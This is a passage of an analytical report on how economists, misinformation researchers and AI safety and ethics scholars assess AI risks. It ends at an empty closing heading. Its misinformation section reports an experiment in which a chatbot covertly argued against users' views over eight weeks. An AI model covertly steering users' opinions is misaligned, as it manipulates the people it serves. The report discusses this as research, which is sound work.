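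They explain the difference between age groups with arithmetic. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Older groups would stay the same size, because people from the next younger group would replace those who aged out. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a loss of jobs for the young. Advertisements for junior and senior positions did fall roughly in parallel.

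In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conceded that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of the decline before 2024, because it became significant only that year once they adjusted for changes at each firm. They did not accept that interest rates explain the rest, because the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations has kept widening long after rates peaked. They also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where the ageing effect should differ less between exposed and unexposed work.

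The 2026 revision of the study directly tests several explanations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity of the occupation to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
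| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for interest rates makes no difference, which is evidence against Iscenko and Curto Millet, but weaker evidence than it seems. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries such as construction, so it may miss what happened to software firms in 2022.

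Education is a more serious problem for the claim that AI is responsible. Adjusting for it halves the gap from 18 points to 9, perhaps because something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn in formal education, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

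The trends before ChatGPT are also a reason for caution. Employment of young people in exposed occupations rose sharply during the pandemic relative to other work, began to fall back in mid-2020, and had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022. Some of the decline since 2020 is therefore a return to normal, but the 18-point decline came after that return.

The result is also much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes to the survey's weights may explain some of the difference. Young people who couldn't get jobs at ADP's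 mostly large clients may also have found work elsewhere.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, the three economists add that estimates adjusted for firm-level changes have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. The original 13% and 16% came from those estimates, so the figure that started much of the debate is now among the less secure. The economists call their findings descriptive and say they cannot yet determine how much of the gap AI caused. AI probably explains some of the decline since 2024, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the decline.

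### Almost no effect in Denmark

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) had better data on who used AI than the Stanford team, which could only compare occupations. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours, so they could compare people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with those that had not. They found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours, and they ruled out an average effect larger than 1%. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that employment among early-career workers also fell in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison did not link the decline to AI.

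This is stronger evidence about cause than the ADP records, but it does not directly contradict them. The Danish results on pay and hours cover people who had jobs, while the American gap comes mostly from people firms did not hire. The finding that workplaces with chatbots created and destroyed jobs at the usual rate comes closer to contradicting the ADP records. However, the surveys ended in 2024, when most people were using chatbots for help with single tasks and few firms had agents that could carry out long tasks.

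### Forecasts of powerful AI and an ordinary economy

In March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published the most detailed set of economists' forecasts. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. The economists included both specialists in AI and technology and well-known members of the Clark Center's panel.

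Participants assigned probabilities to scenarios for AI in 2030. Economists gave 47% to moderate progress, in which AI can complete programming tasks that take a person five days and can run a research laboratory with some supervision. They gave 14% to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms every software engineer and runs a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all industrial work. Economists gave the two scenarios a combined 61% and AI experts gave them 62%, so lower expectations of AI do not explain the economists' calm about the economy.

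They expected the economy to be growing by 2.5% a year in 2050, or 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. Their median forecast across all scenarios was that labour force participation would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 58% in 2050. With rapid AI progress, they expected it to fall to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

It may seem odd to expect a near-normal economy and also expect AI to put millions of people out of work. But the forecast of 55% applies only if AI progress is rapid, and economists gave that a 14% chance. If their answers combined like simple averages, an overall forecast of 58% would imply about 58.5% in the other scenarios:

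0.14 × 55 + 0.86 × 58.5 ≈ 58

The rapid scenario would then lower the overall forecast by only about half a point. The actual answers are medians, which can't be combined exactly this way, but the calculation shows that a drastic outcome has little effect on a forecast when people think it is unlikely.

It does not explain why economists expected so little disruption from the moderate scenario, which they considered much more likely. Many pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centres are slow to build, and firms take time to reorganise. Ageing populations, lower immigration and trade wars could offset some of the gains. These are good reasons to expect slow change up to 2030, but they are weaker for 2050, when firms will have had 20 more years to adapt.

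The economists' overall forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is also four percentage points lower than the US Congressional Budget Office's projection of about 62.2%. The economists were very unsure about the rapid case, where their 80% range for that year ran from 45.5% to 61%.

Most of the economists (72%) supported government retraining for people who leave jobs at high risk of automation. They expected retraining to raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point in the rapid case, offsetting less than a third of the fall they forecast by then. Only 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

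### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson and three other economists, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, released a short statement with more than 200 signatures, including those of 16 Nobel laureates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced it in *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days, the number of signatures was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Signers from outside economics included OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. Korinek had started work at Anthropic in March.

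The statement begins, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." It says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job displacement and benefits such as much higher living standards. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study these changes now and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

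Acemoglu's signature drew attention because he had long doubted the industry's forecasts. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving in those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% in 5% of tasks, productivity would rise by 0.75%. In May 2026, Digital Today reported that his view had changed little, since studies still showed no clear effect on employment or layoffs. In June he told Fortune (2026) that he doubted artificial general intelligence was close, but asked what would happen to democracy if 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find jobs.

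*AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), published the day after the statement, reported that the pace of progress in late 2025 and early 2026 had surprised Acemoglu. He still thought it unrealistic that AI agents would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted. But he had no doubt that AI could do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and said the disruption "would be huge". Guggenheim summarises this as 10% job displacement, which goes further than the quotation because Acemoglu was talking about what AI can do. The task model gives several reasons why that need not equal the number of people who lose work.

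A day later, in his interview with Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu said he would revise his productivity estimates upwards "a little bit, but not radically", so agreement with the industry's forecasts was not his reason for signing. The statement calls for companies to build AI to help workers do more, as he has for about ten years. Some signers were mainly worried by how fast AI was improving, but Acemoglu seems to have been at least as worried about what companies were using it for.

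### What "may" and "could" leave open

Economists can agree that AI "may" become radically more powerful whether they give rapid progress a 14% chance or a 90% chance. The word "could" adds a second uncertainty, because even very powerful AI might change the economy slowly. The statement also contains no prediction about how many jobs might be lost or whether displaced workers would find others.

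Such wording can cover a lot of disagreement. Of the 16 economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s June survey, eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The call to "act now" contains no such hedge, and critics focused on it. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the idea that policymakers should steer a technology before they know what they are doing, and said he was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Korinek answers that societies had decades to adapt to steam but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." This is a good reason to collect better data and prepare support for workers, which would be useful under most forecasts, but a weaker reason to steer AI itself, because a government that misjudges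 the direction could block large benefits. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the statement but thought it too weak because it sets no principle for governments to follow.

### Wealth, power and catastrophe

Job displacement is the only risk the statement names, but economists have raised others, most prominently the concentration of wealth. When the statement came out, Agrawal said that whether AI raises living standards or severely concentrates wealth depends on political choices. The median forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's study was that rapid AI progress would leave the richest 10% of Americans with 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050, a share they last held in 1939.

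Acemoglu also worries about concentration of power, since a few companies train general models on as much of the world's data as they can gather. He is unsure how serious this is. He gave a roughly 30% chance, a number he admitted was made up, that competition and cheap copies will keep the makers of these models from dominating.

Economists mention catastrophe less often. Some in the forecasting study cited existential risk from AI, social collapse and war as reasons growth might end up far from their central forecast, particularly if AI progress is rapid. The published results do not include a ranking of these dangers against job losses.

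## Misinformation researchers and AI-generated content

Misinformation researchers had to adapt less than economists or fairness scholars after ChatGPT's release, because they already studied false text, pictures and recordings, which almost anyone could now make in seconds. *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections*, published by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), reports that an EDMO expert group met throughout 2024 to discuss generative AI. EDMO brings together fact-checkers and academics. Some researchers argued almost immediately after ChatGPT's release that fears of AI-generated misinformation were overblown. The 2024 elections mostly supported their view, but experts in the field became more pessimistic.

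### Why more falsehoods might change little

The best-known sceptical argument comes from Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?* They answered three fears: that generative AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and let propagandists tailor it to each reader. Their reply about quantity goes roughly as follows:

1. A false story has no effect unless someone sees it.
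2. Making more false stories increases how many people see only if such stories were scarce, or if people wanted falsehoods they couldn't find.
3. Neither is true. Misinformation is cheap to make and rarely behind a paywall, and much of it goes unnoticed.
4. The average internet user still sees very little of it. A small, very active group consumes most of it, and these people differ from others in their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access.
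5. AI does not give people more attention to spend, so a larger supply should change little.

They also point out that conspiracy theories are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand for them matters more than supply.

On quality, they note that Photoshop has long let people make convincing fakes, yet many propagandists don't bother, because a crude picture that supports the right story is good enough and a polished one may look less authentic. AI can also improve reliable journalism, which people see far more often than misinformation. They estimate that for misinformation to gain overall, its appeal would have to rise 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content. For example, if someone reads 98 reliable stories and two false ones a month, and AI made the false ones 10% more appealing, the reader might see 0.2 more of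 them. Making reliable stories 0.2% more appealing would add about as many reliable ones.

That calculation assumes that a true story cancels out a false one, regardless of topic. A false claim about where to vote, seen on election day, could do harm that better reporting on the economy would not undo.

AI makes tailored messages cheaper to write but not cheaper to deliver, and tailoring seems to add little to their persuasiveness. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite an experiment in which GPT-4's political messages persuaded people, but the versions tailored to each reader did no better than the generic ones.

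### Replies to the sceptics

People who fight disinformation professionally tend to reject the emphasis on demand. Altay (2026), in *Disinformation in practice*, surveyed 106 French practitioners in the armed forces, government, regulation, civil society and the media. They mostly blamed platforms and how content gets amplified. Their view is partly compatible with the sceptical argument, since a chatbot that writes false stories does not make a platform promote them. But it casts doubt on treating demand as fixed, because a feed that keeps showing someone false stories may turn them into a reader of stories they would never have searched for.

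Another objection is that cheap production helps liars more than journalists. Simon and Altay accept this, because a newspaper caught using AI to mislead would lose its readers' trust, while an anonymous propagandist has little to lose. They still expect a small effect, since the success of misinformation rarely depends on its quality. They also concede that AI content could matter more where little other information is available. The 2023 paper had a related limitation, because most of its evidence came from rich democracies with many competing news outlets.

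Some evidence now suggests that quality matters, at least for text. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a Swiss-based organisation of scientists, combined experiments from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants in total. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*, more recent studies found that people rated AI-written misinformation as more accurate and credible, while scepticism towards fake images and video had grown. These findings concern what people believe once they see misinformation, so they do not test the sceptics' main claim that few people will see it.

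The argument about demand is weakest against the fear that people will stop believing true things, because people can lose trust in media without wanting misinformation. A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that politicians did this before generative AI, and that success depends mostly on whether the public trusts them. However, a small German experiment that Simon and Altay later cited found that seeing deepfakes reduced people's trust in all kinds of media, even after the researchers had told them the content was fake.

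### What researchers found in the 2024 elections

The elections of 2024 were the first large test of these fears. The counts that Simon and Altay collected were low:

| Place or organisation | Content examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
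| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation identified by fact-checkers | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Most election falsehoods used older methods, such as attaching a misleading caption to a real picture.

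These counts probably miss some AI content. Fact-checkers choose what to examine, and they can spot a clumsy fake video much more easily than a paragraph written by a chatbot. The counts are therefore better evidence that recognisable AI fakes were rare than that propagandists hardly used AI.

IPIE (2025) found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. Its researchers classified 69% of the incidents as harmful. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of them and foreign actors a fifth, while 46% had no known source. These figures give a very different impression from the previous results but do not conflict with them, because a country with one reported deepfake counts towards the 80% just as much as a country with hundreds. The database also relies on media reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a harmful fake than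 a campaign that uses AI to translate a speech.

The amount of AI-generated content also doesn't show how much effect it has. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording that seemed to show the pro-European candidate planning electoral fraud went viral. The pro-Russian candidate won, but nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. Researchers who studied the case thought that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia, both already widespread, could explain the result and the recording's popularity. They considered it too simple to call this the first election swung by deepfakes, as some commentators had.

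The Turing Institute found no evidence that AI fakes had meaningfully affected the British or European election results. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. That seems right, since the low volume of AI fakes limits how much they could have done, even though hardly anyone directly measured their effect on votes.

Some experts changed their minds as a result. Simon and Altay quote one working group whose participants all admitted they had expected generative AI to play a bigger role in 2024. This is more direct evidence of changed minds than most surveys provide, though it comes from a single group.

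### Experts grew more pessimistic anyway

Every year since 2023, IPIE has surveyed researchers who study the information environment. The results below come from IPIE (2023); IPIE's *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024), *Trust Under Threat* (2025) and *Trends in the Information Environment* (2025); and the Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026*.

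| Year | Experts | Countries | Share expecting the information environment to worsen | Published result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 289 | 54 | 54% | 55% blamed problems with content moderation on poorly designed AI systems |
| 2024 | 412 | 66 | 63% | 63% said AI-generated content had done harm, and 67% worried about AI's growing impact over the next five years |
| 2025 | 438 | 76 | 72% | Experts rated the effects of search engines more positively than those of AI |
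| 2026 | 470 | 71 | About 75% | Concern about generative AI was rising, especially about video |

In 2023 IPIE reported what experts thought about AI that removes posts, and in 2024 what they thought about AI that creates them. There is therefore no earlier figure to compare with the 63% who saw harm from AI-generated content in 2024, and the 2026 announcement describes rising concern without giving a percentage. The surveys also began several months after ChatGPT's release, so they did not measure what the field thought before it.

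The question about the future is more consistent, although in 2023 it covered the following year in each expert's own country, and the 2024 announcement refers only to "the future". If the respondents were random samples, the nine-point increases in 2024 and 2025 would be slightly larger than their margins of error, and the last increase would be well within its margin. The mix of countries may also have affected the averages. In 2024, 75% of experts on countries outside the rich world expected things to get worse, compared with 63% of the whole sample.

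Even if the increase is real, it may not be about AI. Experts named the owners of social media platforms as the greatest threat in 2024, and platforms were still their biggest concern in 2026. Researchers were also under growing pressure. In 2025, 34% said they censored themselves on social media to protect their careers, and lack of funding had become the main obstacle to their work. Altay, the lead author of the 2024 report, was also a leading sceptic about AI misinformation. Someone can think the information environment is getting worse and still doubt that AI is the main reason.

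Surveys that ask only about AI produce more alarming answers. *The Mitigation Paradox* (Loth and Pahl, 2026) reports a survey of 54 experts on AI disinformation, 78% of whom rated video deepfakes about elections as the most urgent risk. The experts agreed much less about remedies. Government regulation was rated the most effective by 30%, more than any other remedy, but 15% rated it the least effective. The panel was small, and people who specialise in AI disinformation are likely to take it seriously.

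### From fake content to conversation

In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots might pose as people on social media, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation. Two years later, Simon and Altay devoted one section to relationships between people and AI and another to people who get information from chatbots. The Munich Security Conference accepted that fears about the 2024 elections had not come true, but listed persuasive AI tools among the reasons not to be complacent.

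Persuading people through a chatbot avoids several of the obstacles in the original argument. A propagandist has to pay to reach people and then compete for their attention, whereas a chatbot's user started the conversation and is already attentive. The user wants an answer, so persuasion doesn't depend on demand for misinformation, and the chatbot can respond to each objection. But anyone who wants to persuade people this way has to control the chatbot or what it says. Also, only 7% of people in a large international survey in 2025 used generative AI to get news.

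Early experiments showed that conversations with chatbots could change people's minds, often for the better. In one from 2024, talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's secret MK Ultra programme. Simon and Altay took this as a sign that chatbots persuade mainly through facts and that falsehoods might be harder for them to defend, though they conceded that a chatbot could present only the facts that support its case. They also doubted that chatbots were more persuasive than the best existing messages.

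*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are a better measure of persuasion than ratings, because people tend to rate messages they already agree with as more persuasive. The results do not show how many people would choose to talk to an AI that was trying to persuade them.

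Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) came closer to testing persuasion in everyday use. In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

The large difference suggests that the original sceptics were right about exposure, even though AI turned out to be very persuasive. A chatbot can change someone's mind in a direct discussion of a subject, but most people rarely bring up economic policy while asking for help with other things. The effect may therefore have been only one point because people heard few arguments, rather than because they resisted them well. Even so, one point is not trivial. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments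 in which campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. Opinions on a policy are probably easier to change than votes, but a company that shifted all its users' opinions by one point could still have more influence than many campaigns.

Simon and Altay had also argued that close relationships with chatbots would have little political effect, because people rarely change their politics to match a romantic partner's. That comparison is weak, since people tend to choose partners who already agree with them. The eight-week experiment is better evidence for their conclusion, although a chatbot that users treat as a friend might have more influence.

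Misinformation researchers have shifted only part of their attention from fake content to conversations with chatbots. The newest experiments study persuasion, while the experts surveyed by IPIE and by Loth and Pahl still worry a great deal about fake video. Researchers often call both AI misinformation, but a chatbot could move someone's opinion by 21 points without saying anything false, and fact-checks and labels on fake videos would do nothing to prevent that.

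Researchers in a field can therefore come to worry about a different mechanism while the name of the risk stays the same, and surveys can easily miss the change. For instance, machine learning researchers ranked the spread of false information first in 2023. If they ranked it first again today, some of them might be thinking of persuasive chatbots instead of deepfakes, but the survey results would show no change.

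## Whether the fields' priorities moved closer together

Lists of AI risks from different fields have begun to look alike. In 2023 machine learning researchers rated false information as the most concerning scenario, and by 2026 some economists were mentioning extinction. Researchers in these fields may have come to agree on which risks matter most, or they may only have added more risks to their lists.

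### Two ways to measure overlap

Two fields have converged if they share more top-three risks than before, and diverged if they share fewer. If they shared one in 2022 and one in 2026, they have done neither. List expansion means that a field has added risks to its list while its top three stayed the same.

Two measures help to tell these outcomes apart. One compares the whole lists:

whole-list overlap = risks on both lists ÷ distinct risks on either list

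The result is 0 if the lists share no risks and 1 if they contain the same risks. The other measure is top-three overlap, the number of risks that both fields put in their top three.

The same change can look very different depending on the measure. In this hypothetical example, two fields start with four risks each and then add the same three to the bottom of their lists.

| Rank | Fairness scholars | Economists |
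|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased hiring | Job losses |
| 2 | Biased lending | Wage inequality |
| 3 | Stereotypes | Concentrated wealth |
| 4 | Privacy | Privacy |
| 5 (added later) | Deepfakes | Deepfakes |
| 6 (added later) | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| 7 (added later) | Loss of control | Loss of control |

At first the two lists share one of seven distinct risks, an overlap of 0.14. After the additions they share four of ten, or 0.4. Overlap between the full lists has nearly tripled, but their top threes still have no risks in common, and neither field's top priority has changed.

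Comparing only the whole lists can also miss convergence. If both fields later moved loss of control to first place, whole-list overlap would stay at 0.4, but their top threes would now share a risk.

Both measures depend on how finely a list divides the risks. Saeri and colleagues list false information, disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality separately, so a misinformation researcher could fill a top three with risks that would be a single item in another survey. The results could also differ between pairs of fields, since economists could move closer to machine learning researchers while fairness scholars moved further from them. Nobody seems to have asked all four fields to rank the same list at two dates, so there are no figures on either measure for any of the six pairs.

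### The top concerns of 272 experts

The closest substitute is a three-round Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same list of risks. In a Delphi study, participants see the group's answers between rounds. Experts qualified if they had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk.

The team recruited people through its own database, referrals from participants, a public self-nomination form, and professional networks. Of the 826 people invited through the database or referrals, 163 (20%) completed the survey. About two fifths of the panel therefore seem to have come through the form or the networks, for which the team could not calculate a response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

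The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Before revising their ratings, members could also read one another's anonymous reasons. The 24 risks came from a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks.

When the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them, their answers varied widely. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralization of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and the loss of a shared reality and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6% each). Each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the order of these five could easily have been different.

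These shares can also be used to estimate how much two panel members agreed. The chance that two randomly chosen members both named weapons and cyberattacks is 0.268 × 0.268, or about 7%. Adding the equivalent figures for all 24 risks gives the average number of top concerns that two members shared. Only the five largest shares are given here, but they put that average between 0.45 and 0.66 if everyone chose three risks. If members had chosen at random, the average would be 0.375. Two experts from this panel would therefore usually have had no top concern in common.

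Measuring overlap between the fields' full lists would be meaningless here, because everyone saw the same 24 risks. A panel like this can show whether experts rank the listed risks similarly, but not which risks they would have thought of themselves.

The combined results also don't show whether the disagreement is between fields or within them. If a quarter of a panel studies misinformation, and all of them name disinformation while nobody else does, disinformation gets 25%. It would also get 25% if a quarter of the people in every field named it, even though the fields would then not differ on it at all.

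Readers would need the results by discipline to tell these cases apart, but Saeri and colleagues do not give them. They describe the panel by region, gender, type of organisation and area of risk expertise. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, and 4% (nine people) at companies building the most advanced AI. Of the whole panel, 46% claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals, 37% in discrimination, 26% in false information, and 24% in inequality and job quality.

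Those areas of expertise are a poor guide to discipline because members could claim as many as they liked, and the average member claimed more than eight of the 24. Most members specialise in AI risk as a whole. A labour economist who studies wages and has never worked on AI governance would probably not have qualified. Even a breakdown by discipline would therefore have described the people in each field who already thought about many AI risks, and they are likely to agree with one another more than their colleagues do.

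The panel agreed much more about who should act. For nearly every risk, its median rating assigned high or primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments and regulators. Experts who disagree about which danger comes first may therefore support some of the same rules. Part of the panel's agreement may come from the method, since members saw one another's ratings before giving their final answers.

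One study from 2025 cannot show a trend. The wide spread of concerns it found is consistent with experts having agreed in 2022 and then diverged, having disagreed even more in 2022, or not having changed at all. Asking the panel now what it thought in 2022 would not help much, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise as AI develops. That would show change from 2025 onwards, but a baseline from before ChatGPT can no longer be collected.

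### Who writes with whom

Published papers go back to before ChatGPT, and they show whether people in different fields work together. Most studies of these papers compare AI safety with AI ethics, which includes algorithmic fairness. Economists and misinformation researchers hardly appear in them.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. After a language model removed irrelevant matches, 6,442 papers remained. About 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

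They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with a single paper. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people from the same camp. The camps are similar in size, so the share would have been about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the separation. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had a record that mixed safety and ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller also report same-camp shares of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which produce an overall 83.1% only if the calculation contains two groups. They must therefore have either left out the authors with mixed records or assigned them to one side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the people least likely to work across the divide.

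Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the camps depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. In most co-authorship networks a few people have many collaborators, and that accounts for nearly all of this result.

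The share of researcher pairs that are connected at all is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, so the gap between the camps is real but moderate. Because the analysis pools all six years, it cannot show whether the gap was closing or widening.

### Who refers to whom

Researchers can learn from another field without writing papers with anyone in it, so *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers refer to each other's field. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, going back to 2018, and 1,780 safety papers, then used a language model to check the full text of almost all of them. They found no reference to the other field in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers.

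The model also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' concerns. It scored 95.4% of papers low on both. Of the other 163 papers, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without discussing the other field much, 59 discussed and combined them, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. Papers that mainly attacked the other field made up 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers.

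Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but the scores cannot show intent. A paper on a faster way to detect outliers would score lowest simply because its subject gives no reason to mention fairness. It would help to know how often papers in other neighbouring fields discuss each other's work, since 5% might be normal.

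The scoring is somewhat uncertain. When the two researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, but this is a weaker check than independent agreement. The low rate of cross-reference is more certain, because deciding whether a paper mentions another field takes less judgement.

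### Concerns that crossed between fields

Some researchers have taken up another field's problem. In *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lee (2026) argues that machine learning researchers should treat AI's effects on jobs as a scientific question of their own, not only an ethical one. Lee bases this argument on a similarity between problems in machine learning and economics. Machine learning researchers study what happens when a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Economists call a similar problem a structural break, and anyone predicting AI's effect on jobs faces it constantly, because AI's abilities and the way firms organise work keep changing.

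Lee proposes linked forecasts of what AI can do, which firms will adopt it, how they will rearrange work, and how employment and pay will then change. Researchers would test each forecast against results and update it. This could fix a weakness of exposure scores, which measure only what AI could do. But the paper is ambiguous evidence of a change in priorities. It argues that the problem is central to the field, which suggests the field did not already treat it that way. Lee had also already published on industrial robots and labour markets, so the paper's appearance at ICML may reflect Lee's existing interests.

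Researchers in other fields have also borrowed from AI safety. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply the safety researchers' problem of making AI follow human values to the whole economy. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop treating growth in national income as a goal. They argue that companies competing for growth will build AI that pursues growth even if this harms people and the environment. They propose limiting resource use, treating AI as a shared resource, and preferring AI tools to agents that act by themselves.

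These economists discuss human extinction openly, which is unusual in their discipline. But they belong to a minority school, and their main criticism of the growth economy predates ChatGPT. Existential risk gave them another reason for reforms that post-growth scholars already wanted. O'Neill and colleagues also say that most economists, unlike AI researchers, do not expect artificial general intelligence. That contrast seems overstated, since economists and AI experts gave similar odds for AI progress by 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

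Other economists have joined organisations that build or test AI. OpenAI appointed Ronnie Chatterji of Duke University as its first chief economist in 2024. Two organisers of the economists' statement of July 2026 had made similar moves, Anton Korinek to Anthropic and Tom Cunningham from OpenAI to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Economists in these jobs have daily contact with people who worry about loss of control. Most of their published work is still about productivity and employment, so they have brought economics into the laboratories more visibly than they have spread concern about loss of control among other economists.

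Methods seem to spread between the fields more easily than priorities do. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others presented "model cards" at the main fairness conference. In these short documents, developers would report, among other things, how well a model worked for different groups of people. AI companies now publish much longer "system cards" for their major models, with results on cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Safety evaluators have adopted a format from fairness research and used much of it to report on other risks.

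Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar pattern in the 163 papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own. Between 42% and 50% of these papers, depending on the type, dealt with discrimination or toxic content as a risk, compared with 35% of the rest. But only 18% to 25% worked on methods for making systems fairer, compared with 30% of the rest. These differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so they may be due to chance.

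The two fields overlap most directly on human values. Safety researchers have techniques for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. Of the 59 papers that discussed and combined both fields' concerns, about 31% dealt with moral reasoning, three times the share among disengaged papers. The fields almost never combine their work on technical robustness. None of the 59 papers worked on defending models against attack, which a fifth of disengaged papers covered.

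### Convergence, lasting division or longer lists

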